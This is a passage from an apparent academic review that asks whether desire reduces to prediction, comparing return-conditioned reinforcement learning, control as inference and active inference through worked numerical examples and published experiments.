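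Yang and colleagues also dispute the theorem behind ESPER. They imagine an agent that makes two binary choices, and they group its episodes into two clusters by whether the choices match. The world is deterministic, so the clusters don't depend on luck. But a policy that sees only the current state can't remember its first choice, so when it tries to imitate the cluster with matching choices, its own choices match only half the time. The counterexample works against policies without memory, but *You Can't Count on Luck* states the theorem for policies that see the whole history, which can match their second choice to their first.

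When there is an opponent, a high return may also reflect the opponent's mistakes. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, study a game in which the agent chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 8 and a risky option. Against the best opponent, the risky option gives 5 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1, or 6 on average. An earlier method allowed for the opponent's best play but ignored the transition probabilities, so it could value the risky option at 15. Tang and colleagues' method maximises over the agent's actions, minimises over the opponent's and averages over chance. It had the highest worst-case return of the three methods they compared across five such games.

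### Worlds that are nearly deterministic

Most of the environments in which return-conditioned policies have done well are deterministic or close to it. Štrupl and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of training rounds, an agent's reliability in fulfilling its commands changes continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random, so a small enough amount of randomness does little harm. But if the environment is already random, reliability can jump after an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities, as one of their examples shows.

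The policies are less stable than the results they achieve. From the second round of training onwards, a tiny change in the environment can produce a very different policy, even when the environment is almost deterministic. For unlimited training, Štrupl and colleagues prove stability only for two special cases and for updates that each mix in some random behaviour, as one variant of the Decision Transformer roughly does.

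These results are about fulfilling the command, so they don't protect against a bad command. Suppose the gamble succeeded only once in a million attempts. The world would be very nearly deterministic, but an agent asked for a return of 0 would still gamble every time, because no other action ever gives 0. This would be the best policy for that command, even though its average return would be almost −20.

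### Actions mistaken for evidence

A model can make false inferences from its own actions as well as from the requested return. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

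The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize. Now suppose the model chooses a box itself. It picks box 1 at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, just as it would have done for box 2 if it had picked that one.

The solution is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which Ortega and colleagues write using the do-operator from the theory of causation. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so it reveals nothing about the variable's usual causes:

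P(prize in box 1 | open box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The effect persists when the model gets feedback. In another example, an expert who knows which of five arms is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the model tries arm 3 and gets no reward. This should reduce its probability that arm 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the model also treats its choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because an arm the expert chooses is probably the best one. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that conditioned on its own actions settled on a bad arm in two of its runs, while the model that treated them as interventions found the best arm in all three.

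They apply the same diagnosis to requested returns. The user chooses the goal, so the model shouldn't infer anything about hidden facts from it. A model that conditions on the goal as if it were an observation will make such inferences anyway, as the gambling agent did when it concluded that it was going to win.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that a model can also be wrong about its own future behaviour. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model conditioned on winning also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win every time. It favours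 the heart because random players who started with a diamond usually chose a heart later and lost.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions corrects both kinds of error. In the card game, each round doubles the odds that the model starts with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1, and after nine rounds it starts with one 99% of the time. But retraining can't correct the request for a return of 0, because the agent would gather more records of gambling and imitate the 10% that won.

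### Cause, control and desire

One could take these repairs as support for the Humean view, since each stops the agent's goals from affecting its expectations. Under exact inference, the probability of winning the gamble depends on how bad it would be to lose. If losing gave a reward of −1 instead of −20, the posterior probability of a win, given that the agent gambled, would be 23% instead of almost 100%. This is wishful thinking, and it fails the test of whether the goal can vary while the world model stays fixed. With Levine's repair, the agent expects to win 10% of the time whatever the rewards are. *You Can't Count on Luck* and Yang and colleagues impose the same independence on the requests their models accept.

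A critic can reply that the repairs separate cause from evidence, a distinction that has nothing to do with desire. The prize-or-frog model supports this reply well, because it needs the do-operator even though it only imitates an expert and has no goal of its own. An agent that wanted the frog would need the same correction.

The reply works for the boxes but doesn't fully explain the gamble. The action and the luck both cause the return, and the return is evidence of both. If we treated the request as an intervention on the return, it would be evidence of neither, and the agent would go back to gambling half the time. A repair must let the request influence the action but not the forecast of luck. For that, the designer must specify what the agent controls, which the distinction between cause and evidence doesn't do.

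Being able to control an outcome is also different from wanting it. Each method uses a separate part to rank the options: the reward function in Levine's method, the user's choice of −5 over −18 in ESPER, and the search for the highest V(z) in Yang and colleagues' method. If Yang and colleagues' program searched for the lowest V(z) instead, its forecasts would be just as accurate, but it would reliably get the worst result it had learned to produce.

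I think the Humean gains something from the repairs all the same.

After the designer's repair, the "observation" of success can change only what the agent does, whereas an ordinary observation can change its beliefs about anything it hasn't seen. Anyone who thinks wanting is a kind of expecting has to explain why this one expectation must not change the agent's beliefs about the world. They could answer that it is an expectation about the agent's own behaviour, like that of a person who expects to take the stairs because they intend to. But a return of 0 also depends on luck, so this answer works only if the agent limits such expectations to what it can bring about.

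## Early active inference: action driven by predictions that resist correction

In early models of active inference, the agent has one model of how its sensations will unfold, and it acts to make them unfold that way. It has no reward function, and nobody gives it a request or an imaginary observation of success. The idea comes from predictive processing. Junker and colleagues call these models "optimistic" to distinguish them from models since 2015 that store preferences separately.

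### Surprise and free energy

The surprise of an observation x is −log P(x), where P is the agent's own model. The agent need not feel anything. When the coffee tin looked empty, the surprise was 1.35. An agent usually can't calculate its surprise directly, so it minimises an upper bound on it called the variational free energy, which is the negative of the evidence lower bound.

Perception can lower the free energy only as far as the surprise, which it reaches when the agent's belief about the tin matches the true posterior. To lower the free energy further, the agent has to change what it senses. If it refilled the tin and the tin then looked full, the surprise would be −log 0.74, or 0.30.

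*Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) explains why a living thing might behave like this. A fish survives only within a narrow range of conditions, and being out of water is a very improbable state for a fish. An animal that keeps its average surprise low, measured against what is normal for its kind, therefore tends to stay in conditions it can survive.

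### Raising an arm

On this theory, the brain raises an arm by using a prediction in place of a motor command. It predicts the signals it would get from the muscles and joints if the arm were already up. Because the actual signals differ, reflex arcs, the nerve pathways behind simple reflexes, contract the muscles until the difference is gone.

The brain could also remove the difference by accepting that the arm is down. Which of these happens depends on precision, the inverse variance of a prediction or signal. Let x be the height of the hand, from 0 at the agent's side to 1 above its head. The agent predicts a height of 1 with precision B, senses x with precision A, and forms an estimate μ. Leaving out constants, the free energy is

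F = ½ A (x − μ)² + ½ B (μ − 1)²

Perception chooses the μ that minimises F:

μ = (A x + B) / (A + B)

The reflexes move the hand in whichever direction lowers F, with a force of A(μ − x). Suppose that A is 1, the hand starts at 0, and lifting it takes a force of 0.18. If B is 9, the estimate and the force both start at 0.9. The hand rises toward the estimate and stops at 0.8, where the remaining force just supports its weight. If B is 1/9, the estimate stays close to the hand's actual position, at 0.1, and the force is too weak to lift the hand.

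Precision matters here because the hand has weight. If nothing opposed the reflexes, even the weak prediction would raise the hand all the way, only more slowly.

The strong prediction also makes the agent misjudge its hand's position, since it estimates a height of 0.9 before the hand has moved. This error mostly disappears within half a second, but it is a more serious problem for goals that take longer to reach.

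### The mountain car

Friston and colleagues first built an agent whose model was a Lorenz attractor, a set of equations that produces endless, irregular loops. Nothing in its environment moved like that, and without action the agent would have come to rest. But it predicted that it would loop, with a standard deviation of only 0.0003, so it pushed itself along the loops, even when outside forces disturbed it.

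They then turned to the mountain-car problem, a version of which Adamiat and colleagues used later. An underpowered car has to park on a hill. Programs usually learn this from rewards, but Friston and colleagues used none. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They chose a distribution of positions and speeds centred on the parking place, and searched for extra forces that would carry a passive car there from anywhere on the track.
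2. They put the agent in this car for 16 trials with its actions switched off. Random pushes displaced the car, the extra forces brought it back, and the agent learned how the car moved.
3. They removed the extra forces, stopped all further learning and switched the agent's actions on.

The car backed up the slope, picked up speed, climbed the hill and used a little force to stay there. It did the same in a simulated wind. The agent's model contained no actions. It predicted the motion that the extra forces had previously caused, and when that motion didn't occur, the engine produced it.

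Lowering the precision of the learned expectations impaired the car's movement, as the arm example would suggest. At first the car rocked back and forth cautiously, building up more speed than it needed. With less precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and with less still it stopped working against gravity. Friston and colleagues compare this with the poverty of movement in Parkinson's disease, and suggest that dopamine encodes precision, whereas most researchers think it encodes errors in predicted reward.

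Friston and colleagues set the goal in the first step, when they chose where to centre their distribution. Had they centred it on the valley floor, the same training would have produced a car that stayed there. They concede that one could say they did "all the hard work" in building the training environment, but answer that the agent never had to optimise a policy: "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". A later version of the car, in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, receives a cost function, whereas *What is value* shows how prior beliefs can replace cost functions.

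The agent may still have a desire, even if the experimenters instilled it. Children's tastes are desires even when their parents instilled them. But the experimenters' role does rule out the idea that an agent can get its goals merely by predicting well, because the agent in the car would have predicted just as well after training in an environment that led nowhere useful.

The decision to stop learning before the test also matters. An agent that kept learning might have found out that the hill doesn't carry cars to the top. Or it might have taken its own success as confirmation that the hill does, since its model had no way to attribute that success to the engine.

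### The dark room

Friston and colleagues report that friends "invariably" respond to the theory by saying that an agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should go to a dark room, where nothing happens, and stay there. They reply that this describes going to bed well, but that it can't last, because the person will eventually become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, and those states are surprising.

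Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), argues that the problem is more serious than this, because hunger is easy to predict. If he lay in the dark, he could forecast its course: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

The two sides use different probabilities. For an agent that hasn't eaten since yesterday, a good forecast might give hunger a probability of 0.99, so being hungry has a surprise of only 0.01. If the agent also has a fixed expectation of being fed, which gives hunger a probability of 0.01, the surprise relative to that expectation is 4.6. Friston's answer to the dark-room problem depends on using the fixed expectation, although the forecast is more accurate. He says that "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms", so a person in one is surprised and leaves.

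Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), accept that this gets the agent out of the room, but worry that it makes the theory trivial. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. They compare this with an argument by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who held that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves with nobody to reward them, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that an account that fits any possible behaviour doesn't explain behaviour.

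Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that agents have to be optimists. An animal's model may include the expectation of adequate glucose throughout a famine, and that expectation drives the animal to forage. Some expectations have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz and finds that she isn't will revise the expectation, so what was working as a goal comes to work as a belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues therefore see direction of fit as constantly negotiated, depending on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about the expected state.

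They also reply that the charge of triviality applies to explanations based on desire, since saying that people give to charity because they want to act charitably is no more informative. This is fair, and it suggests that both theories need an independent way to find out what the agent expects or wants. Physiologists can measure the glucose level that the body defends, but nobody has a comparable measurement for dancing.

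Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond by imagining a more comfortable room, with a drip that supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat set to the right temperature. The room meets every bodily expectation, yet people would still leave. If they leave because they also make optimistic predictions about hikes and friends, the theory needs to explain what makes a prediction optimistic. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone conclude that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so the theory tacitly reintroduces desires.

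Van de Cruys and colleagues could drop the word "optimistic" and say only that some predictions are precise. That would answer the complaint about definitions, but it would make Sun and Firestone's other example harder to explain. People who confidently predict that they will drink too much on a night out bring less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If confident predictions fulfilled themselves, this one should make them drink, and friends who had heard it should top up their glasses. Similarly, an investor who expects a crash does not try to cause one.

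Van de Cruys and colleagues' best answer is that precise predictions about the body's own position and movement have a special link to action, which a forecast about the stock market, for example, lacks. But this divides predictions into those that drive movement and those that only forecast, and a Humean will say that the first group function as desires.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) defends the theory differently, arguing that an agent that minimises its prediction errors over the long term will leave the room to learn about the world. Sun and Firestone object that "long term" could mean a day or a lifetime, and that people reread poems they know by heart. A terminally ill patient may also finally take a trip they have long wanted, even though they have little future left to predict.

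### Can a prediction motivate?

Klein's objection goes beyond the dark room problem. He thinks predictions alone don't motivate action, and that the proposals for making them do so are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable.

The intractability arises because an agent without utilities needs a separate prediction for each set of options. An agent that assigns a utility to each of ten drinks can use those ten numbers to choose from any menu of them. Without utilities, it needs a prediction of the form "when these drinks are available, I will have this one" for each of the 1,023 possible menus. It could instead give each drink a strength of prediction and take the strongest, but those strengths would then serve as utilities.

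Klein also notes a difficulty, which he credits to Wolfgang Schwartz, for the common view that what we perceive is our brain's best current prediction. If that view is right and we act by predicting the goal state, we would have to hallucinate the goal to move towards it. The agent's estimate of 0.9 in the arm example is a mild case of this. Klein thinks real organisms may have various kinds of motivational states that fit the free-energy principle, but that the principle is then a highly idealised model and literally false of the world.

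Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2020) that the worry is misplaced. On Clark's account, desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape an agent's predictions, some of which can bring about action. Clark writes that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". Wanting a glass of water means predicting that one is drinking it, which produces errors that drinking would remove. More precise predictions motivate more strongly.

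This view explains how a want can fade into a mere expectation, as with the child who gave up on maths, without anything moving from one store in the mind to another. It has more trouble explaining what raises the precision of "I am drinking water" when the agent is thirsty and lowers it when the water is unsafe. Junker and colleagues warn that if the agent adjusts precision as it sees fit, the theory has explained one agent by putting another inside it. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, propose that feelings adjust precision. That avoids the inner agent, but a Humean could reply that feelings now determine which predictions the agent pursues. Klein (2020) raised the related difficulty that a prediction firm enough to drive action is too firm to revise when the agent learns that the action is no longer worthwhile.

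### Neurons that play Pong

In the most publicised experiment on these ideas, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) grew mouse or human neurons on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball in a simplified version of the video game Pong. Activity in different areas of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

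The culture received no reward. When the paddle hit the ball, the chip gave every electrode the same signal, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen across 399 sessions. Rallies grew longer in the 101 sessions with mouse cells and the 138 with human cells, but not in the three control groups: chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulation with a paddle that moved at random. The human cells played worse than the empty chips at first but ended better than all the controls.

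A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Only cultures that received unpredictable stimulation improved significantly over time. Cultures whose chip went silent after a miss did worse than these, but better than cultures for which the ball bounced and play continued. This is relevant to the dark room problem because a culture that sought silence should have learned to miss. Kagan and colleagues suggest that silence was a weaker form of unpredictability, since the ball still restarted at random afterwards.

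The evidence that prediction was the cause is weaker. The two kinds of feedback also differed in frequency and duration, and Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that rapid, regular stimulation may stabilise connections between neurons while irregular stimulation disrupts them. A culture could then improve because its successful activity patterns lasted longer, whether or not it predicted anything. The researchers used disorder in the neurons' activity as a measure of surprise. Disorder rose after unpredictable stimulation, as expected, but it rose even more after periods without stimulation, which produced less learning. The cultures also seemed to start afresh in each session. Kagan and colleagues call the results supportive but not conclusive.

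Critics mostly attacked the language. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), by thirty researchers, disputed that the cultures showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), called the results interesting but "simple" circuit responses. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used their terms technically, with "sentience" meaning responsiveness to sensory impressions and "beliefs" meaning posterior probability distributions.

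On those definitions, we can't tell from the experiment whether the cultures had beliefs or desires in the sense that matters to a Humean. Kagan and colleagues also chose the goal. The neurons may have been generally averse to unpredictable stimulation, but hitting the ball was a goal only because the stimulation followed misses. If it had followed hits instead, the theory implies that the cultures would have learned to miss.

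### Applying the four tests

The mountain-car agent's expectation about how the car will move behaves like a desire in only some respects, whereas the observation of success in control as inference behaved like one throughout.

The expectation changed with the evidence from every push during the 16 training trials, as a belief should, but stayed fixed during the test because Friston and colleagues had switched learning off. An expectation of adequate glucose that lasts through a famine resists evidence permanently, as a desire does.

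The second test supports those who want to remove desires. In early active inference, the expected motion is the world model, so a designer cannot make the car prefer the valley floor without changing what it predicts about the hill. In the other frameworks, the designer could change the goal and leave the world model alone.

The expectation guides the car's actions but hardly ranks them, because the car responds to its current error and never compares two plans. Junker and colleagues ask what such an agent would do if it had two equally precise predictions that couldn't both come true, like a donkey midway between two bales of hay. An agent that maximises expected utility would also face a tie, but it would still have a score for each bale.

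The agent acquired its expectation through ordinary perceptual learning, from evidence about how the car moved. The evidence was accurate when the agent received it, but the experimenters had rigged the environment it came from.

One state therefore serves as both belief and desire, which is the strongest case for removing desire as a separate kind of state. But that state has to be false. On the ordinary hill, the car's model describes forces that don't exist. Junker and colleagues cite Wanja Wiese's phrase for what such agents need, "systematic misrepresentations of the environment". An error in the felt position of an arm does little harm, but an animal in a famine has to know how scarce food is to decide how far to walk and how much to eat today. Clark could answer that the false prediction concerns only the animal's own glucose, and that its model of the landscape can stay accurate.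 But the animal's decisions also depend on its actual glucose level, so it would need both an accurate estimate that changes with the evidence and an expectation that resists correction and drives it to forage. Models that score plans by expected free energy explicitly separate the two.

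## Expected free energy: preferred outcomes stored apart from the world model

The mountain-car agent used one set of expectations as both its model of the hill and its goal. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value* (2015), Friston and five co-authors described an agent that keeps a list of preferred outcomes separate from its world model. It forecasts the results of several plans, compares each forecast with the list, and considers how much each plan would teach it. A plan's expected free energy combines these into one score, and the agent tends to choose plans with low scores.

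Junker and colleagues call this theory "preference" predictive processing, and as far as they know, it was the first of its kind. They think that both supporters and critics have confused it with the older "optimistic" version. They read the newer models as containing both beliefs and desires, whereas Friston and colleagues describe the same models as replacing desires with prior beliefs.

### The three matrices

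In these models, the agent can't see the state of the world directly. The hidden state produces an observation, and the next state depends only on the current one and on what the agent does. Three tables of probabilities hold the agent's knowledge and preferences:

- Matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. For the coffee drinker, it would include the 10% chance that a tin with coffee in it looks empty from the doorway.
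- Matrix B gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action, such as the chance that a walk down the corridor ends in the kitchen.
- Matrix C gives a probability to each outcome, with higher probabilities for better outcomes.

A and B make up the agent's world model, and C is its preference distribution. The standard versions include equations for updating A and B after each observation. Junker and colleagues note that researchers have written far less about updating C, which designers usually fix in advance.

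Active inference researchers call a fixed sequence of actions a "policy". Calling it a "plan" avoids confusion with reinforcement learning, where a policy specifies what to do in every state.

### Scoring a plan

To score a plan, the agent uses B to forecast the hidden states it would lead to, and A to forecast what the agent would observe there. If q(s | plan) and q(o | plan) are these forecasts, the expected free energy for a single step is

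G(plan) = −Σ q(o | plan) × log C(o) − E[ KL( q(s | o, plan) ‖ q(s | plan) ) ]

The first term is the expected surprise, or how surprising the plan's outcomes would be, on average, to someone who took C as a forecast. The second is the expected information gain. The KL divergence measures how far an observation would shift the agent's belief about the hidden state, and E averages over the observations the agent might make. For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up the scores across steps.

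The expected information gain equals the entropy of the forecast observations minus the average entropy of the observations within each state. Substituting this into the formula gives a second version:

G(plan) = KL( q(o | plan) ‖ C(o) ) + E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

The first term, risk, measures how far the forecast is from the preferences. The second term, ambiguity, is the entropy H of the observations in a given state, averaged by E over the states the plan might lead to. Ambiguity is high when the observations would be hard to predict even if the state were known.

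The agent gives each plan a probability with a softmax function, where the sum runs over all plans:

P(plan) = exp(−G(plan)) / Σ exp(−G(plan′))

Suppose the coffee drinker thinks there is an 80% chance of coffee in the tin, and doesn't mind whether the tin looks full or empty, so C gives each sight a probability of 0.5. The drinker can glance at the tin from the doorway, or walk over, look inside and find out for certain.

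| Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance from the doorway | 0.693 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.325 | 0.445 |
| Look inside | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |

The agent looks inside with probability 0.56. It has no preference about what it will see, so it favours this plan only because the plan is more informative.

### An agent that prefers red and expects blue

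Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in blue surroundings. To put numbers on their example, suppose C gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. The agent is in a blue room, and it can always tell what colour a room is, so there is no ambiguity. It will certainly see blue if it stays, and has a 0.2 probability of finding red if it leaves.

Risk of staying: 1 × log(1 / 0.1) = 2.30

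Risk of leaving: 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.1) = 1.36

The exponentials of the negative risks are 0.100 and 0.256, so the agent leaves with probability 0.256 / 0.356, or about 0.72, even though it expects to see blue when it gets there. An optimistic agent would have had to predict red to move.

Some versions multiply G by a precision before applying the softmax. With a precision of 5, this agent would leave 99% of the time, without any change in its forecasts. Precision played a similar role in the arm-raising model, but there it also distorted the agent's estimate of where its hand was. Junker and colleagues regard the precision of plans as motivational force. Their example is a dieter who correctly predicts that cake would satisfy a preference for rich food, but gives the plan to keep to the diet so much precision that they choose it instead.

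### Matching preferences instead of maximising them

Suppose the agent could choose between always seeing red and seeing red 90% of the time. Always seeing red has a risk of log(1 / 0.9), or 0.105. The forecast for the other plan is identical to C, so its risk is zero and it scores better. An agent that maximised expected utility would choose to see red every time.

An agent that minimises a KL divergence gets credit for uncertain forecasts, as the coffee drinker did when it went to the kitchen against its own interests. Expected free energy gives this credit only for uncertainty that the agent's observations would resolve. The following three plans show the difference:

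| Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a room that is always red | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Enter one of ten rooms at random, nine red and one blue | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Enter a room whose lamp is red 90% of the time, at random | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

The ten rooms and the flickering lamp offer the same chance of red. With the ten rooms, the agent learns something from the colour about which room it has entered, and this exactly makes up for the chance of blue. With the lamp, the agent already knows where it is and learns nothing, so that plan ranks last. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that an agent's preference between two actions can change completely in this way while its forecast of what it will observe stays the same. A 2013 forerunner of the theory used only the divergence and would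 have scored the two plans equally.

Expected free energy gives an action credit for information even if the agent can't use it. An agent making its last choice would still choose the ten rooms over the room that is always red.

Matching can also lead an agent away from what it prefers. Suppose we reverse the preferences, so that C gives blue a probability of 0.9, and put the agent back in the blue room. Staying has a risk of 0.105 and leaving has a risk of 0.044, so the agent leaves 52% of the time. Leaving has the lower risk because seeing blue 80% of the time is closer to the 90% in C, measured by KL divergence, than seeing it all the time.

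Whether this is a fault depends on what the numbers in C mean. Gottwald and Braun describe them as the preferred frequencies of outcomes. Someone who wants fish nine days out of ten and meat on the tenth should try to match those frequencies. But if the 0.9 represents how much better blue is than red, as it does when a designer encodes utilities as exponentials, the agent has no reason to seek red.

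Even when C is read as a set of frequencies, it can differ from what the agent expects. A diner can want fish nine days out of ten while knowing that the canteen serves it only on Fridays. The frequency reading makes C look more like an expectation because people also forecast frequencies.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when an active inference agent behaves like a reward maximiser. They build the preferences from a reward R for each state:

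C(s) ∝ exp(β × R(s))

The paper, which Friston co-authored, describes β as a measure of "how motivated the agent is" to reach the most rewarding states. As β increases, the differences in reward grow while the credit for uncertainty stays the same. Doubling β in the red-and-blue example raises C for red from 0.9 to 0.988. Always seeing red then has a risk of 0.012, compared with 0.127 for seeing it 90% of the time, so the agent now prefers always seeing red. This preference switches when C for red passes about 0.96.

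Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit as β goes to infinity, any plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie for reward and the agent can see the state directly, it picks the one whose future states are most uncertain. They interpret this as the agent keeping its options open.

However, a plan in this scheme is a fixed list of actions, so even the best plan can earn less than an agent that adapts to what it sees. Suppose one door gives a guaranteed reward of 0.6, and another leads at random to one of two rooms, each with two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 in one room, the right button does so in the other, and the wrong button gives nothing. An agent that looked around before pressing would always get 1. But a plan to take the second door and press a button fixed in advance has an expected reward of only 0.5,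 so the standard scheme chooses the guaranteed 0.6. Da Costa and colleagues show that this scheme maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further.

A newer version, sophisticated inference, fixes this by working backwards from the last step. It scores each action assuming that the agent will then choose the best action in whatever state it reaches. In the same limit, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps, provided that the agent knows the rewards and how the world works and infers the hidden states exactly. It then coincides with backward induction, a standard dynamic programming method.

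Da Costa and colleagues, citing Schwartenbeck et al. (2015), say that people are not pure reward maximisers, since they explore and keep their options open. They add that exploring usually earns more reward in the long run. Curiosity in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that people have some aim other than reward. Even good evidence that people match their preferences would only show how they use C, because both matching and maximising require something that specifies preferences, as C does.

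### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how the choice of preferences affects what an agent does and learns. Their agents had to cross a grid of nine tiles from the top left corner to the bottom right. They could see which tile they were on, but they had to learn where each move led and had no record of their past moves. Of the 256 possible four-move plans, only six reached the goal.

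Torresan and colleagues varied the preferences in two ways. A "hard" preference put nearly all the probability on one tile, while a "soft" one spread it across tiles according to their distance from the goal. Some agents also had a different preference distribution for each step, which laid out a route through intermediate tiles. The researchers call this goal shaping. They trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

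All ten agents with hard preferences and a route to follow reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences and a route took longer to learn and occasionally failed afterwards. Without a route, both types learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply at around episode 50 before recovering to at least 60% in most episodes. Among the agents without a route, those with soft preferences did slightly better, spending 15% of their time on the goal tile compared with 14.2% for those with hard preferences, out of a possible 20%. The agents without a route learned more about the grid and eventually discovered all six solutions.

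Torresan and colleagues trace many of the failures to the lower risk that uncertain forecasts receive. Suppose C gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. If the agent knows that a move ends on one of the other tiles, the risk is log(1 / 0.01), or 4.61. If it gives all nine tiles equal probability, the risk is 1.91. A familiar plan that solves the task passes through three other tiles before reaching the goal, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08, or 13.9. If the agent can't predict at all where a plan leads at any of its four steps, the plan's total risk is 7.6, so it scores better than the plan that is sure to succeed.

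In the experiment, two other parts of the method limited the damage. The agents penalised plans that explained their observations poorly. They also chose each action by summing the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step, so the six solutions had a combined influence. Trying an unfamiliar plan taught the agents where it led, which could correct the mistake. An agent with hard preferences and a route avoided the problem because its forecast for the right plan matched its preferences at every step.

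Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing C is effectively designing a reward function. They compare soft and hard preferences to dense and sparse rewards, and goal shaping to rewarding a learner for intermediate steps. In their view, goals do not emerge from minimising free energy alone. This fits the mountain-car experiment, in which the designers chose the parking place, although with C designers can write their choice directly into the agent.

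### How it differs from control as inference

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, trace the main difference between the two methods to where each encodes value. Control as inference encodes it in a likelihood, the probability of success, while active inference encodes it in a prior over observations. They also wrote a version of active inference with value in the likelihood. Its objective had no information-gain term and was identical to the control-as-inference objective when the agent could see the state of the world.

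They also extended control as inference to hidden states, which adds a term that favours clear observations even when they provide no new information. If the coffee drinker already knew that the tin was full, this term would still favour looking inside over glancing from the doorway, because the view is clearer. Expected free energy would be 0.693 for both options, because the agent would have nothing to learn from either.

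Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, see less difference between the two frameworks. They treat the optimality variable as a way to turn any cost into a log-probability, and derive active inference as a form of control as inference with hidden states and a cost on observations. The objective they attribute to active inference has no separate information-gain term, so their result is compatible with that of Millidge and colleagues.

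Their construction shows how one formula can serve both belief and desire. The agent has a single series of "measurements", which are its actual sensor readings up to the present and the readings the designer wants after that. Minimising the free energy of the past readings gives an estimate of where the agent has been, and minimising that of the future readings gives a course of action. The observation model describes sensor noise for the past readings and the cost of missing the target for the future ones. The direction of fit also changes at the present, because the agent should revise its estimates to fit the past readings but change its plans to fit the future ones.

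Gottwald and Braun compare what different methods do with a preferred distribution. One of them, Jeffrey conditioning, draws an outcome from C and then infers which action would best explain it. For the red-and-blue agent, with equal prior probabilities for the actions, the results are:

| Method | Chance of leaving the blue room | Chance of choosing red always over red 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
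| Jeffrey conditioning on C | 94% | 47% |
| Control as inference, exact | 72% | 52% |
| Control as inference, fixed dynamics | 61% | 55% |
| Expected free energy | 72% | 47% |

Jeffrey conditioning makes the agent too likely to leave because it sets a goal without accounting for whether the agent can achieve it. The two forms of control as inference that treat C as the probability of success always favour red. For the first choice, expected free energy gives the same result as exact control as inference, to the nearest percentage point, but for the second it favours the plan that matches C. Gottwald and Braun show that a 2018 version of active inference, which multiplies C directly into the model, is a special case of control as inference.

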